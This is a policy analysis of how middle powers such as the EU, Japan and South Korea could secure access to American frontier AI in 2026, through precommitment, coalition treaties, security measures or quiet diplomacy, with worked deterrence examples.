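American opinion on open models is divided. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter to Washington on the subject in July 2026, and that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign. Closer ties with China carry a clearer risk. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht predicted that foreign firms seeking restricted American models would have to pass checks on their Chinese connections. A South Korean bank that signed with a Chinese cloud company might therefore lose its chance of joining a programme like Glasswing.

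Political alignment with Beijing would go much further. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* argues that middle powers should be willing to turn to China if Washington does not give them enough access. Most governments that have moved closer to China on AI have tried to keep the American option open too.

Kazakhstan is the clearest example of a country working with both the United States and China. It joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and three weeks later became a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Fortune's *Everyone is hedging* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan signed an investment deal worth up to $10 billion involving Nvidia in 2026, and received a record $2.8 billion of direct investment from China in 2025. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks the rivalry gives such "swing countries" power, because Beijing needs partners and Washington does not want to lose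 them.

The evidence that hedging caused these gains is weak. The Chinese investment came before Kazakhstan joined either group, and Kazakhstan's minerals and cheap electricity would attract both sides anyway. The State Department has since warned that countries cannot be trusted partners in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in rival initiatives. A former Kazakh diplomat called the country's position "very precarious".

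The United Arab Emirates gained American technology in the opposite way, after G42 agreed to cut its Chinese ties. A country may benefit from having a Chinese option to trade away, but it can only do so once. Germany and Japan rely on American military protection, so they would risk far more than Kazakhstan by joining the Chinese organisation, though they can download Kimi without joining it.

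## What would committing in advance to leverage and security involve?

Withholding chipmaking machines or closing a data centre would hurt a middle power as well as the United States. A country that lost its frontier access might therefore decide not to retaliate, and officials in Washington could count on that when planning a cutoff. A middle power could respond to this problem with precommitment, which means binding itself in advance to retaliate, so that others expect it to do so even if it would hurt itself. It could also invest in security, so that American officials have less reason to refuse access and a refusal does less harm.

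### Threats that are costly to carry out

The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, distinguishes threats people would want to carry out from threats they would not. A firm that says it will match a competitor's price cut would do so anyway. A union that threatens a long strike over a few cents an hour would lose more from the strike than it could win, and makes the threat hoping the employer will give way. If the employer refuses, the threat has failed and the union has little reason to strike.

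Schelling's remedy is to change one's own incentives where the other side can see it. Suppose a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. The seller won't believe that $16,000 is the final offer, because the buyer would rather pay more than lose the house. So the buyer makes a binding $5,000 bet with a third person that he won't pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. However, the seller could pay the third person to cancel the bet.

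Governments can commit in advance by making it painful to back down. They can publicly promise a response, send negotiators with a mandate that only parliament can change, or argue that giving way once would weaken them in every later dispute. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, calls this "tying hands". A leader who breaks the promise faces "audience costs", such as lost votes at home. Governments can instead "sink costs" by spending money up front to show they are serious, for example by mobilising troops. A middle power that bought spare computing capacity before any dispute would be sinking costs, and it could use that capacity if it lost access to foreign AI.

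Powerful states have the same difficulty. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) recounts that after 1945 the United States had to convince others it would go to war over distant interests. One of Schelling's solutions was to station a small force where it could not escape, which makes it much harder for the government that sent it to stay out of a war.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Washington would gain 10 by cutting a country off from American AI, but would lose 40 if the country retaliated by withholding something the American AI industry needs. If the chance of retaliation is *p*, Washington's expected gain is 10 − 40*p*. This is zero when *p* is 25%, so any higher chance of retaliation should deter Washington.

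After a cutoff, the country has to decide whether to respond. Suppose access is worth 30 to it, and responding would cost 15, including lost sales and American retaliation, with a 30% chance of restoring access. The expected benefit is 9 (0.3 × 30), so responding would leave the country 6 worse off than doing nothing. American officials can make the same calculation beforehand, so they conclude that the country will not respond and go ahead with the cutoff.

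Now suppose the government has promised its parliament that it would respond to a cutoff, and would lose 8 in votes and reputation if it did nothing. It would then respond, because it would lose only 6 by doing so. Any penalty above 6 has the same effect. Washington then expects to lose 30 from a cutoff, so it leaves the country's access alone, and the country incurs neither loss.

The threat of retaliation can deter American officials even if they aren't sure the country will carry it out. If they thought there was a 40% chance that its government would lose more than 6 by backing down, their expected loss would be 16, compared with a gain of 10. The explanation for Schelling's 2005 Nobel Prize in economics, reproduced by Indiana University, credits him with showing that uncertain retaliation is more credible and more efficient than certain retaliation.

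A country that has committed in advance loses 36 in a cutoff instead of 30, because it also has to carry out a response that harms itself. Committing is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of a cutoff by more than a sixth, for example from 12% to below 10%. If a loud announcement angered Washington and made a cutoff more likely, the country would face both a higher chance of a cutoff and a larger loss if one happened.

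### From theory to policy

A government that wanted to bind itself would first have to define what would trigger its threat. Schelling advises leaving as little room for judgement as possible, because once a threat has failed, both sides will look for an excuse to avoid the punishment. He also recommends tying the threat to visible acts rather than intentions. A US government order that denies a country's organisations a model for more than 14 days while American organisations can use it might therefore be a better trigger than "unfair treatment on AI".

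The events of June 2026 show why the trigger's wording matters. Americans lost Fable 5 too, so this trigger would never have applied to it. For Mythos 5, the 14 days would have started on 26 June, when Commerce let approved American organisations use the model again. Commerce lifted the controls four days later, so the trigger would not have applied to Mythos 5 either, although foreign partners still had to wait for the model. If the trigger had covered any order aimed at foreigners, whatever happened to Americans, the deadline would have passed on 26 June, while the controls were still in force.

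Neither version covers limits that a company sets itself, such as Anthropic's pause on general releases. It would be hard to prove that a model had been secretly slowed or downgraded, which Gupta calls a "soft kill switch". A government could regularly measure the speed and quality of the service, and Gupta also proposes that contracts require suppliers to disclose changes in a model's capability or accuracy.

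The response can start small and grow. In Schelling's example of foreign aid, nobody believes a donor's threat to end all aid over a minor misuse of funds, but a small reduction for each misuse is easy to believe. In the worked example, suppose the country loses 2 by using a mild measure that has a 10% chance of restoring access. The expected benefit is 3, so the country would use the measure even without committing in advance. But if Washington loses only 12 from the measure, it deters a cutoff only when the chance that the country responds exceeds 83%, so the response has to be almost automatic.

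A European country's plan might look like this:

| Days after the trigger | Response | Cost to the country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Move essential users to a substitute model and request talks | Low |
| 14 | Pause new public contracts with American cloud companies | Low to moderate |
| 45 | Delay export licences for new chipmaking machines | Moderate |
| 120 | Refuse those licences, and permits for new American data centres | High |

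The third step would take years to reduce the supply of chips, so its early effect would come mostly through investors. Washington could also restrict access gradually, delaying new models for allies by two weeks, then a month, then three months, without ever doing anything dramatic enough to set off a response. For such cases, Schelling advises attaching a small penalty to each further step instead of waiting for a single red line to be crossed.

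A coalition of middle powers would also need to agree on who decides whether to respond. Washington can press ministers to do nothing if they are free to choose on the day, but an automatic response could start a trade war by mistake. The "snapback" mechanism in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes, falls between the two. Any participant could notify the UN Security Council of a serious breach, and UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used the mechanism in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. The coalition could likewise require a vote to stop a response instead of a vote to start one, so that Washington could not block the response by winning over one or two hesitant members.

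The threat must also come with a promise to stop the measures if Washington restores access. If Washington expected them to continue anyway, it would gain nothing by restoring access. Schelling adds that a party that gives way needs an excuse. In June, Anthropic's new classifier let Commerce say it had ended the controls because a security problem was solved. A coalition should leave room for a similar explanation, even if its members believe their own pressure restored access.

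### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

The European Union already has a law with all these parts. *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), known as the Anti-Coercion Instrument, lets the EU respond to economic pressure from other countries. Some European leaders wanted to use it in the Greenland dispute of January 2026.

The trigger is a foreign measure, or the threat of one, that affects trade or investment and aims to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act. The June order probably would not have qualified, because Washington demanded nothing from Europe. The case Draghi feared, in which a US administration makes access to models conditional on changes to Europe's digital rules, fits much better. Even then, the EU would have to consider whether Washington was acting on a legitimate concern that other countries recognise, such as international security, as American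 officials would certainly claim.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the foreign measure | European Commission | Normally up to 4 months |
| Decide that it is coercion | Member states in the Council, by qualified majority | 8 weeks, normally 10 at most |
| Seek a settlement and assess whether to respond | European Commission | Up to 6 months, or longer if the case justifies it |
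| Approve the response | Commission, with the backing of a committee of member states | No fixed limit |
| Wait before the measures apply | European Commission sets the date | Usually up to 3 months |

If each step took the full time allowed, the process would last about 15 months, whereas the June controls lasted 18 days. A united EU could move much faster, since most of these periods are maximums, but it could hardly have finished the first step before Commerce backed down.

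Supporters of a response would need to win two votes by qualified majority, which usually means at least 15 of the 27 member states with at least 65% of the EU's population. The first vote decides whether coercion exists. In the second, the committee has to approve the measures, and the Commission cannot adopt them if the committee reaches no opinion. No single country has a veto, but four or more countries with over 35% of the population could block either vote, and the United States would know which governments to lobby.

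The possible measures include tariffs, exclusion from public contracts, limits on services and investment, weaker protection for American intellectual property, and restrictions on exports, even of goods already subject to export control. The EU could therefore in principle restrict sales of lithography machines through a joint decision, although its member states normally issue the licences. Any response must be proportionate and may not exceed the injury to the EU. This rules out threats that rely on being far larger than the offence, but it also makes the response more credible.

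Two features closely resemble Schelling's advice. When the EU adopts measures, it normally delays them and tells the other country that they will apply unless the coercion stops. This leaves the other country with what Schelling calls the "last clear chance" to avoid the harm. And if a country has only threatened to act, the EU can approve its response in advance, to take effect on the day the threat is carried out. For example, if Washington announced a deadline for changing a digital law, the EU could approve its response before the deadline if it finished the earlier steps in time.

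The EU must suspend its measures while the other country suspends the coercion, and end them if the two sides reach a settlement. It can suspend or amend them urgently when necessary, but it has no similarly fast way to start them. The law also requires the Commission to cooperate with other countries under the same pressure. If Japan, South Korea and the EU lost access to a model at the same time, they could coordinate the timing of their responses.

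The European Union could make the instrument more useful for AI without changing the law. It could state which kinds of conditions on model access it would treat as coercion, prepare a list of measures and calculate what each would cost. Officials could then complete the examination in weeks. The two votes would still be needed, so a response would remain uncertain, but a chance of response above the threshold in the worked example might be enough.

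### Davidson's two-stage plan

Tom Davidson of Forethought proposed a much more ambitious commitment in 2026. He expects American companies to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every task. He thinks the United States could then produce, say, 99% of the world's output, leaving middle powers with little to bargain with. Until then, the United States needs their help to stay ahead of China, and Davidson wants them to use that leverage while they have it.

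In the first stage, middle powers would keep as much economic and military strength as possible during the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. They would insist on the same commercial terms as American companies and on comparable access for their armed forces. If Washington refused, they would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States. Davidson admits this is far outside what politicians now consider acceptable, but thinks that may change as governments realise what AI means for their security.

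The threat is hard to believe for the reason Schelling gives, which is that carrying it out would harm the countries making it far more than it would help them. Germany, Japan and South Korea rely on American military protection. The United States could also withhold the American parts that Dutch chipmaking machines need, and China could later withdraw whatever access it had promised.

On the other hand, a threat this large can work even if it is unlikely to be carried out. If Washington's loss from falling behind China were 400 instead of 40, a chance of more than 2.5% would outweigh a gain of 10. That is probably the best argument for keeping the Chinese option open. But the risk of such a large loss would also give Washington a strong reason to act first, by moving chip production home or taking tighter control of ASML's American suppliers.

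If the allies supply chips in return for access, the United States may no longer need the chips once it has superintelligence, and could break the deal. Davidson therefore suggests that the allies demand "kill switches" on American data centres, an idea he credits to the AI Futures Project. If Washington withdrew access, the allies could destroy the data centres. A related idea is to put data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as in space. He thinks this could become realistic only much later, after the world has grasped how much advanced AI matters.

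Patell and Guest examine milder devices of this kind, though their aim is to reassure American adversaries, not allies. The United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. A second device would automatically cut the power to important military data centres if it detected an American first strike. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today.

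A compute-for-access deal already includes a weak form of the first device. If Microsoft keeps 350,000 chips near Frankfurt, the United States has something to lose there. Much less is at stake than in Davidson's plan, but the amount can grow through ordinary investment, and the deal doesn't require asking Washington for the power to destroy a data centre in Virginia.

The second stage applies if the United States is heading for complete dominance anyway. The middle powers would first ask for a pause in AI development. If that failed, they would demand that superintelligence be built to refuse to help any government subjugate them. The United States could still become as rich and secure as it liked. Davidson thinks it might accept, since it would give up only the option of controlling other nations and would gain their cooperation.

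Davidson also sees a possible obstacle to such a commitment. To bind itself fully, the American government would have to be unable to retrain the AI, switch it off or build a more powerful one without the same limits, which would in effect hand military and political power to a machine permanently. A milder version would last two years, in the hope that the allies' control over chip supplies would matter more by then. For now, Davidson suggests smaller requests. Allies could ask to see the model specifications (the documents that set out how a developer wants its AI to behave) for systems that the US government uses, and could argue that military AI should obey international law.

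### A treaty to stop superintelligence

ControlAI, a campaign group, and Conjecture, an AI company, propose a different kind of coalition, in which middle powers would prevent anyone from building superintelligence. They think superintelligence could cause human extinction or leave one country permanently in charge. They call siding with a superpower a "Vassal's Wager", because the middle power has to hope that the superpower can control its AI and will respect its allies' sovereignty after winning the AI race.

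The proposed treaty would restrict members' exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and their imports of AI services from non-members. It would define red lines for dangerous AI research and attach a penalty to each one. The penalties would escalate from stricter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and complete economic isolation. In the most extreme cases, members could treat the research as an imminent attack and claim a right to use force in self-defence. All members would respond together so that no country faced retaliation alone.

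In practice, the coalition would demand that others accept inspections. These would build on a system like the one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. The coalition's own treaty is meant to pressure countries into joining such a system, even if neither the United States nor China cooperates at first.

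The treaty would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The EU, the UK, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia would easily meet the economic condition, but together they have less than a tenth of the world's people, so they would need India or several other populous countries to join. That coalition would be much broader than those formed around chips or joint research.

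| | Davidson's plan | ControlAI and Conjecture's treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Share in frontier AI and remain independent | Prevent superintelligence |
| Trigger | Washington denies adequate access | A country crosses a research red line |
| Main pressure | Redirect chips and tools to China | Joint trade restrictions on every country outside the treaty |
| Most extreme measure | Destroy American data centres | Use force in self-defence |
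| Effect on members' access | Meant to secure it | Restricts imports of American and Chinese AI services |

The two plans conflict. Davidson wants middle powers to use more American AI and invest in the companies that make it, while the treaty would restrict their purchases until the United States joined. A country could use the same lithography machines as leverage for either purpose, but it couldn't both promise to deliver them in return for access and withhold them until development stopped.

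### Credibility, escalation and verification

The treaty follows Schelling's advice more closely than Davidson's plan does, because its red lines are public and its members act together. But it would require them to isolate the world's largest economy, at great cost to their own economies. The United States could also make offers or threats to each member separately. The proposal's supporters accept this and suggest heavy penalties for leaving, but they think the coalition would hold only if its members truly believed that superintelligence threatened their survival.

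*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that leaders may be unwilling to enforce limits by force, which would weaken deterrence. It also argues that leaders frightened enough to limit their own AI development would probably be frightened enough to enforce the limits on others. That argument may hold for a country that fears extinction, but not for one that has lost a useful model for a few weeks, so a government would be unwise to borrow the treaty's most extreme threats for a dispute about access.

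Commitments also weaken over time. Patell and Guest describe a "power shift problem", in which a penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a state that powerful AI has made much richer and stronger. In the worked example, if the gain from a cutoff rose from 10 to 50, even a certain loss of 40 would not deter Washington. They add that a country's intentions can change with its leaders. The next administration may not honor an agreement that the present one sincerely means to keep.

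Larger threats carry a greater risk of escalation. An attack on data centres in the United States would be an act of war against a nuclear power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states would disable a rival's AI project if they thought it was about to give the rival a monopoly on power, and that an American crash programme would typically lead to extreme escalation. Davidson acknowledges that a world with several strong powers may be more prone to war and to reckless AI races.

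Even a trade measure can lead to a fight that neither side wanted. Suppose the EU binds itself to withhold machines after a cutoff, while Congress binds the president to impose tariffs on any country that withholds them. Each side means to deter the other, but a single disputed order could set off both responses. Schelling notes that both parties would then want to undo their commitments but might fail to agree on how.

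Verification is the weakest part of Davidson's second stage. The allies would have to know that every powerful American system would refuse to help subjugate them, and that no secret system lacked this limit. Patell and Guest point out that someone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse. A system that kept to the limit might also help build a successor without it, or do ordinary research that later led to a weapon. Davidson compares the task to predicting "who would win this civil war".

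An access agreement is far easier to check than a guarantee about what superintelligence will do, so a modest commitment about access is more likely to work. A hospital can see whether a new model is available on the promised day, and a government can compare its terms with those of American customers.

### Protecting the model and checking its users

American officials have three security reasons to keep a model from foreigners: thieves might copy it, rivals might train on its answers, and criminals might use it for attacks. A middle power can reduce all three risks without threatening anyone.

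Theft is the main worry when a model runs abroad. Leicht writes that many countries outside the United States haven't begun to think about securing data centres, and advises would-be importers to do so. Operators can keep the weights encrypted except inside the chips, vet staff, require two people to approve sensitive changes, and hire outside teams to try to break in.

They can also limit how fast data leaves the building. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte, and each server that holds them can send out only one megabit per second, which is enough for text answers to many users. Stealing the weights through one server would take about 93 days. A thief who controlled 100 servers could do it in less than a day, so the operator also has to monitor total traffic. A spy could avoid the limit by carrying the weights out on a storage device, which is why the vetting and the encryption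 matter.

Customer checks address the other two dangers. A supplier can confirm who is behind an account, look for links to hostile states, and watch for the huge number of queries that distillation requires. A middle power could help by verifying its own hospitals, banks and laboratories, and by prosecuting companies that resell access. Countries that prepare early for stricter checks may be approved sooner.

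But good customer checks can also make a cutoff easier. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality in June, it could have cut off Germans and Canadians while keeping Americans connected, and Washington would have faced fewer complaints at home. Middle powers should therefore offer these checks in return for a concession, such as a standing exemption for the users they have verified.

### Limiting the damage

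A country that quickly fixes security flaws in its systems has less to fear from attackers with better models, and it needs frontier models less urgently itself. Leicht argues more broadly that Mythos alarmed people because companies really were vulnerable to attacks using the flaws it could find. If defenders fixed the most obvious weaknesses before the next such model arrived, governments would have less reason to restrict it. He makes the same argument about biology, where suppliers could screen orders for dangerous material before making it.

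One country's defences won't determine what Washington decides, because Washington worries mainly about attacks on American hospitals and power grids, but they protect that country either way. A national cyber agency could keep the best open-weight model on its own servers, test every new release, and look for security flaws in the ministry and bank software that no American company will examine. It could also switch off its American models for a day each year to see what stops working. This would show the government which users need guaranteed frontier access and which can manage with a substitute.

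Data centres also need physical protection. During the war between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Gupta calls these the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure. In March, Iran named 18 technology companies as legitimate targets, arguing that they contributed to military action against it. The list included Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, all of which had agreements by May to provide AI on the Pentagon's classified networks.

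American compute hosted abroad may therefore be a target for attack. Air defences, spare electrical equipment and copies of important data in other countries would reduce the harm. So would spreading the chips across several sites. If an operator divides 350,000 chips equally among five sites, a strike that destroys one site destroys a fifth of the chips. But five sites have more entrances to guard and more staff to vet than one, so spreading out the chips to protect them from drones can make theft easier.

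Gupta would put civilian and military computing in separate buildings with different legal owners. The laws of war protect civilian objects, but a data centre that serves both a hospital and an army's targeting system can lose that protection. Separation costs more because the two sides can't share spare capacity. An enemy may also ignore the distinction, but the host would at least know which site to defend most heavily.

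| Measure | Removes an American reason to refuse? | Limits the damage of a cutoff? | Needs a threat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | Yes, fear of theft | No | No |
| Checking customers | Yes, fear of misuse and distillation | No, and it may make a cutoff easier | No |
| National cyber defence | Partly | Yes | No |
| Physical protection | Partly, by making hosting safer | No, but it limits damage from attacks | No |
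| A tested substitute model | No | Yes | No |
| Prepared trade measures | No | Only if they shorten it | Yes |
| Ability to disable data centres | No, it adds a reason | No | Yes |

Threats and security can also undermine each other. An American company will place its best model in Frankfurt only if it trusts Germany to keep the weights safe. If Germany has also reserved the right to seize the site in a dispute, the company has to consider that Germany itself might take the weights. They could reduce this problem by agreeing that Germany may take over the chips but never the weights, and by using servers that erase the model if anyone enters without permission. Germany would then hold valuable hardware on which it could run an open-weight model, and the company would not risk losing its weights.

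## What is the case for public restraint and gradual progress?

A government that announces how it would punish a cutoff of AI access may provoke the dispute it wants to prevent. Public restraint means avoiding declared threats and open quarrels while building capacity at home and negotiating in private. Its supporters believe that open threats invite American retaliation in trade and defence, and that foreigners have the most influence in Washington when few politicians are paying attention. They also expect most of a middle power's gains to come from using AI well, which doesn't require winning a dispute with the United States.

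Much of this case comes from Leicht, who still wants middle powers to strengthen their negotiating positions and look for leverage. He objects to using that leverage to change how Americans develop AI, and to publicizing the attempt.

### How an open threat can backfire

Suppose an official at the US Commerce Department wants to exempt Canada from a restriction on a new model. If Canada has asked quietly, the official can present the exemption as a technical correction. If Canada's prime minister has threatened on television to withhold electricity or minerals, the same exemption looks like surrender, and an American company that lobbies for it looks disloyal. Canada must also then carry out the threat or lose credibility, whereas a government that has kept quiet can still make a threat later.

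Washington has shown that it will use trade measures in a technology dispute. In August 2026 Britain signalled that it might reconsider its digital services tax after the Trump administration threatened tariffs of 100% (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). Britain had kept the tax but had not threatened anyone. Polite diplomacy may therefore do little for a country whose laws Washington dislikes, unless the country also changes them.

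In his January 2026 essay on AI safety, Leicht argues that openly announced plans to constrain the United States have made international agreements harder to reach. The EU has often influenced companies worldwide through the "Brussels effect": companies follow European rules everywhere because a separate product for Europe would cost too much. A treaty or a national law might have had a similar side effect on American AI developers. But campaigners presented that effect as their purpose, he writes, and Americans responded by rejecting international governance more forcefully. Opponents in the United States now dismiss safety proposals as "European-style", so American supporters have to answer the charge of importing foreign rules.

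He makes a similar argument about the treaty that ControlAI and Conjecture proposed. He praises the proposal's honesty about how much pressure it would take to change American policy. But he thinks that if it became well known, Americans would see it as an attempt to regulate their economy without consulting their voters, and would reasonably take offence. Middle-power governments would also distrust advisers who asked them to sacrifice national interests for a global mission.

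Leicht names no agreement that failed for this reason, so his claim is a judgement about the political mood. It also concerns influence over how Americans develop AI, not access to their models. Because AI now attracts so much political attention, countries that negotiate quietly can avoid drawing more of it but can no longer count on Washington overlooking them.

### The race to adopt AI

In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball offer a more hopeful reason for restraint. They argue that a middle power was never going to win the race to build frontier AI, so it can concentrate on adapting its government and economy to models built elsewhere. Unlike many of the poorest countries, it has a working economy and civil service to transform.

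They set out four problems for governments to solve. The first is how to guarantee lasting access to imported models. The second is how to reorganise public services, since a tax office that adds a chatbot to its old procedures will gain little. The third is how to find bottlenecks in the AI economy that domestic firms can occupy. The fourth is how to support citizens as income moves from wages to profits, and from their own country to the countries that build AI.

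That last problem is harder for a middle power than for the United States. If a Dutch accounting firm replaces half its staff with an American model, the Netherlands loses income tax while much of the new profit goes to California. As Leicht argues, a government with AI companies at home can tax their profits and redistribute the money, but other governments can do little.

Ministers can start on much of this work without Washington's agreement. Leicht also proposes that they fund stronger defences against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI. Many middle powers are already rearming, which gives such projects a budget and a political justification.

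*The Race Worth Winning* offers less guidance on how middle powers can secure access to frontier AI. Leicht and Ball leave open which contracts or institutions could guarantee that access, and the more successfully a country adopts foreign AI, the more a cutoff would hurt it.

### Aligning with one superpower

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes a more formal way of cooperating, the "align" pathway, in which a middle power commits to either American or Chinese technology in exchange for guaranteed access, preferential treatment, security and lower costs. The other three pathways are to specialise in part of the supply chain, share resources with other countries, or hedge by combining suppliers from several countries.

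Aligning with one superpower suits a country that faces a serious military threat, has few engineers, or is already close to that superpower. It is quick, and it avoids the expense of building models or managing many suppliers. But the country may have to accept the superpower's standards where they conflict with its preferences, and it loses access to the rival's technology and markets. It also has few alternatives if the superpower's priorities change.

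To limit these dangers, Chatham House recommends "informed dependence", in which the country knows what it is giving up and keeps a way out. A written agreement would set out each side's obligations, the access guarantee, the rules for data and the conditions for suspending the arrangement. The country would also keep enough technical staff to check the foreign systems. It should use its location, market or energy to win concessions in private when it aligns, since it will have less to offer afterwards. Chatham House's main example is the UAE, whose alignment did not protect it from the June cutoff.

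*In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (Leicht, AI Frontiers, 2025) considers a superpower that treats AI as a military resource. Its partners would have to be both hard to replace and demonstrably trustworthy, like the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Public restraint would help a middle power avoid damaging trust, but it would not make the country hard to replace. If the superpower mainly wanted to sell AI, a middle power would need little more than the money to buy it. In 2026 Washington did both, promoting AI exports while restricting the models with the strongest cyber abilities.

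### What gradual progress had delivered by December 2026

The G7's June talks about "trusted partners" do not appear to have produced any public terms. South Korea's experience suggests that even a formal status can disappear quickly. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran 2026) recounts that in early 2025 South Korea joined the top tier of the AI Diffusion Framework, a Biden administration plan to control chip exports by country. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would scrap the framework, which had never been enforced.

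Commerce formally abolished it in November 2026 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The same rule introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Tran presents Singapore as a model of careful cooperation with several powers, but the new requirement still applies to it.

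Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the White House chooses who receives the newest models. As long as it does, formal status may matter little for access to those models.

Testing agreements give a government's AI security institute early access to a model. In late September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop giving new models to Britain's AI Security Institute before release. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that it wanted an American review first "because they're American companies". The companies did not object, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*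 (2026) interprets the reversal as a softer stance on international safety work.

Kommersant links the American request to the institute's exclusion from Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic had released that model more than three weeks before the request became public. By then, Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The United States reversed course in little more than two weeks, but it is unclear whether British diplomacy, the companies' wishes or second thoughts in Washington caused the reversal. It only restored what the testers had before and gives British banks no access. Companies are allowed to share their models but are not required to.

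Middle powers can also cooperate on safety without US permission. Chatham House wants them to build on the loose network through which they already share information about AI risks. It argues that the alarm over Mythos gave them a rare chance to prepare together for a cyber crisis.

Britain's Technology Prosperity Deal with the United States shows how slowly a broad bilateral agreement can move. The deal is an informal memorandum covering nuclear energy, quantum technology, AI research, common standards, and exports of data centres and models. Technology companies announced £31 billion of investment alongside it. According to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026), talks had restarted by February 2026, but disputes over Britain's digital tax and online safety rules were still holding up the deal in October.

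Meanwhile, in September, the British defence ministry and the Pentagon announced a narrower partnership on AI and autonomous systems (Business Quarter, *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure*, 2026). They plan to work on protecting critical infrastructure and on systems that both countries' forces can use together. This is good evidence for gradual progress because it involves military users, who may most need restricted models. But cooperating on defence systems does not give Britain a right to use any particular model.

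Washington also makes deals over chips. In November it agreed to let Qatar import advanced chips worth tens of billions of dollars, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for AI.

The broadest effort is the American AI Exports Program, now called the American SI Exports Program. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out its rules. Groups of companies offer foreign buyers a complete package of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. The agency received 78 applications, and in November the Commerce Department named the first 33 approved groups. American diplomats will offer these groups' packages to foreign governments from a "menu", according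 to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026).

Approved packages can get faster export reviews and referrals for federal financing, but approval does not guarantee a licence or any money. The benefits go to the sellers, so a German hospital that buys a package gains no rights against the US government. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in June against using the programme to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway.

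Its rules leave some room for quiet bargaining. In exceptional cases, a foreign firm can supply the models or most of the hardware in a package for its own country, so France could ask Washington to include Mistral. The International Trade Administration sees a stronger case for packages aimed at markets where buyers might otherwise choose technology from a country such as China. An ally that would never buy Chinese technology may therefore get less attention than a country that might.

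Pax Silica has made smaller advances. In August the State Department launched a programme under the initiative to speed up trade with allies in AI-related goods, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). In November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration that sets up five working groups to protect sensitive technology but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*.

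| Arrangement | Delivered by early December 2026 | Does it guarantee access to models? |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted-partner status | G7 talks, with no known public terms | No |
| Testing by Britain's institute | Developers may again share models before release | No, and only testers benefit |
| UK–US Technology Prosperity Deal | A memorandum and partly revived talks | No |
| UK–US defence AI partnership | A plan for joint work | No known guarantee |
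| Qatar's agreement | Permission to import chips | No |
| American SI Exports Program | 33 approved groups of sellers | No |
| Pax Silica | Working groups and a trade programme | No |

### What an announcement costs

An example with invented numbers shows when a public commitment is worth the risk. Suppose a country values its access at 30 and faces a 20% chance of a cutoff each year. Declaring that it would retaliate lowers that chance to 10%, which saves the country 3 a year on average (0.10 × 30). But the declaration may also provoke a reprisal, such as a tariff, that would cost the country 25. The declaration is worth making only if it raises the yearly chance of a reprisal by less than 12 percentage points (3 ÷ 25).

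The limit is lower if the country would carry out its threat. In the earlier precommitment example, retaliating raised the country's loss in a cutoff from 30 to 36. The expected yearly loss would then fall by only 2.4, from 6 to 3.6, and the limit would be 9.6 points.

A country with a good substitute has less reason to announce anything. If access to the best model were worth only 3 more than using an open-weight one, the original declaration would save 0.3 a year, and an extra reprisal risk of 1.2 points would cancel the benefit. If the country adopted so much AI that access became worth 60, it would take an extra risk of 24 points to cancel the benefit. Successful adoption therefore strengthens the case for a public commitment, even though governments may have kept quiet to concentrate on adoption.

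The result also depends on how long Washington would keep retaliating. It might punish the announcement once and then accept it, while the lower risk of a cutoff lasted for years. Over five years, the original declaration would save 15, so it would be worth making unless it raised the chance of that single reprisal by more than 60 percentage points. These figures are hypothetical, since nobody knows the real ones.

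### If time runs out

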